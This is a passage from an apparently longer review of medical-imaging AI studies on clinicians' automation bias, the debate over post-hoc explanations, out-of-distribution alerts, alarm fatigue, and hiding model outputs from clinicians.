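Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 cases, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong AI suggestion about how suspicious the image was. Wrong suggestions cut inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

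Some of this effect isn't specific to AI advice. The same paper describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice, but researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried.

Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice also overstates the harm, because a clinician might have made an error anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis had also been wrong. In the other 12, the model seems to have turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Across the whole trial, 477 readings went from wrong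 to correct.

The model could mislead only pathologists whose unaided diagnosis was correct. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were correct: the 12 that changed, the 26 where the final diagnosis was right, and one other. So when the pathologist had been right and the model was wrong, the pathologist switched to the model's diagnosis at least 31% of the time.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias or none, which suggests that lack of effort explains part of the bias in the other studies. The mammography result shows that expertise doesn't reliably remove the bias. Testing clinicians with obvious errors may also make them look more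 careful than they are. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used deliberately extreme unsafe recommendations, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how readily physicians follow dangerous advice.

### The argument against explanations for single patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argued before most of these experiments that current explanations are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, disagree with such critics but set out their case in detail. It rests on four premises:

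1. An explanation added afterwards only approximates the model, so it may not describe how the model reached this patient's output.
2. Even an accurate heatmap shows where the influential pixels are, without showing how the model used them.
3. Knowing how a model reached an answer doesn't show that the answer is right.
4. In experiments, explanations have often failed to make people rely on a model only when they should.

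Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that developers should validate models rigorously on internal and external data, and that explainability should not be a condition for clinical use.

The first premise proves less than it seems to, since an approximation can be good enough for a particular purpose, and a simple additive model provides exact explanations. The third premise is the strongest, because a model can rely on the right part of the lung and still be wrong. In the large X-ray study described earlier, the location of the heat was almost unrelated to whether the model's prediction was correct. The fourth depends on the task, as the lung lesion experiment shows. But validation measures how often a model is right across many patients, so it can't reveal that a particular scan belongs to a child.

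Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating the model's reasoning. They cite the lung lesion experiment and another study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. They also point out that doctors' stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet their colleagues rely on those reasons. This is a fair objection to holding software to a higher standard, but it leaves open whether a hospital's radiologists will make fewer mistakes with a heatmap on the screen.

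Another reply is to have developers, rather than clinicians, use the explanations. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests comparing the variables that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to wrong ones, and checking whether age, race or gender has too much influence. A developer can look at thousands of cases and test each suspicion by experiment, which a doctor with one patient can't do. This use of explanations is compatible with Ghassemi and colleagues' argument, which concerns decisions about individuals.

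Explanations might also help a doctor or patient contest an output. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining them with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses, so that clinicians can justify following or overriding it. The explanations must be faithful to the model, because disproving a reason it never used gives no grounds for contesting its output. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a causal effect. A patient could then try to change something that predicts heart disease but doesn't contribute to it.

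Explanations might also help trainees learn. To find out, researchers need to test how well trainees read new scans later, without the software, because accuracy with the heatmap on the screen doesn't show whether they have learned.

### Warnings about unusual inputs

Warnings are simpler for clinicians to use than heatmaps because clinicians don't have to work out what a warning implies about the model. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed mock-up warnings to four radiologists and four other physicians who were reading chest X-rays for pneumonia. Some X-rays appeared to be of children and carried an alert that the input was unlike the training data.

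All four non-radiologists wanted this alert in future, but only one radiologist did. Four participants said they had disregarded the model's suggestion because of the alert, and another called it a nuisance. Even without an alert, participants often dismissed heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the lungs, unlike the clinicians in the *JAMA* study. These interviews with eight people can't show whether the alert made anyone more accurate.

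Radensky and colleagues then measured accuracy with 33 radiologists, but only for alerts about very high or very low model confidence. Each radiologist read nine X-rays with the alerts and nine without. The alerts made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the model was right or wrong. Accuracy had little room to improve, since the radiologists' first, unaided answers were right for an average of seven of the eight X-rays where the model's confidence was very high or very low. The screen also showed the confidence as a number in both conditions, so the alerts mostly emphasized information the radiologists already had. The study didn't test how alerts about unfamiliar inputs, which would give radiologists new information, affect accuracy.

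Such a test might find the same result as earlier work that Radensky and colleagues cite. People who saw information about a model's training data were less likely to follow its wrong recommendations on abnormal images, but they were no more accurate, perhaps because they still had to find the right answer themselves.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after seeing many of them, especially false ones. It multiplies with the detector's own misses:

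share of unfamiliar scans handled properly = share flagged × share of those alarms that staff act on

If a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scans but staff act on half of those alarms, only 45% of the unfamiliar scans get a response. Radensky and colleagues mention alarm fatigue as a complication in healthcare but didn't measure it, and a session of 18 X-rays is too short for it to develop. Measuring it would require recording how quickly staff respond to alarms, and what they do, over weeks of ordinary work at a realistic alarm rate.

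### Hiding the output instead

Withholding an output avoids automation bias because the clinician has no advice to follow. Simulations of deferral usually assume that the clinician then decides as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using the same three diagnoses as the *JAMA* study.

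Each clinician treated three patients unaided and then six with a model. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. Using the known diagnoses, the researchers chose to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, to imitate an imperfect detector. The table covers only the diagnoses whose predictions were chosen for withholding.

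| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment (false positives) | Missed treatment (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the software's output brought unneeded treatment back to the level seen without the software, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without it. They may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The staff who took a missing alert on a child's head scan as reassurance made a similar mistake. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference reliably.

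Everyone did the unaided cases first, so order or tiredness could explain some of the change from that baseline. In the randomised comparison, which is between the other two rows, withholding reduced unneeded treatment by 14 points and left missed treatment almost unchanged. This is a better result for withholding than the paper's full title suggests, since it ends "but Increases False Negatives".

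A real detector will also hide correct outputs, and the *JAMA* figures give a rough idea of the cost. Let *b* be the accuracy gained from a good output, *h* the accuracy lost to a misleading one, and *c* the accuracy lost when clinicians see that the software has withheld something. Withholding beats showing if the share of alarms that concern misleading outputs is greater than

(*b* + *c*) / (*b* + *h*)

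With *b* = 2.9, *h* = 11.3 and *c* = 0, this share is 20%. If *c* is 7 points, the gap between the unaided and withheld rows above, it rises to 70%. That gap was not statistically significant and comes from a different study, so hospitals can't use either figure as a threshold. But the share depends heavily on how people react to a withheld output, which tests of the detector alone can't measure.

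Neither experiment compared withholding an output with showing it beside a warning. Jabbour and colleagues had no group that saw a warning, and Radensky and colleagues had no group whose output was withheld. The withheld predictions were also known to be wrong when they were chosen, whereas an OOD alarm would usually hide all of the model's output for an unfamiliar patient. A trial comparing the two approaches would need both groups, an unaided group, and a working detector, including its false alarms. Physicians' preferences don't settle which approach is better. When Radensky and colleagues asked six physicians whether they wanted to see a suggestion that the software flagged as less reliable, two did not, and four did in at least some situations.
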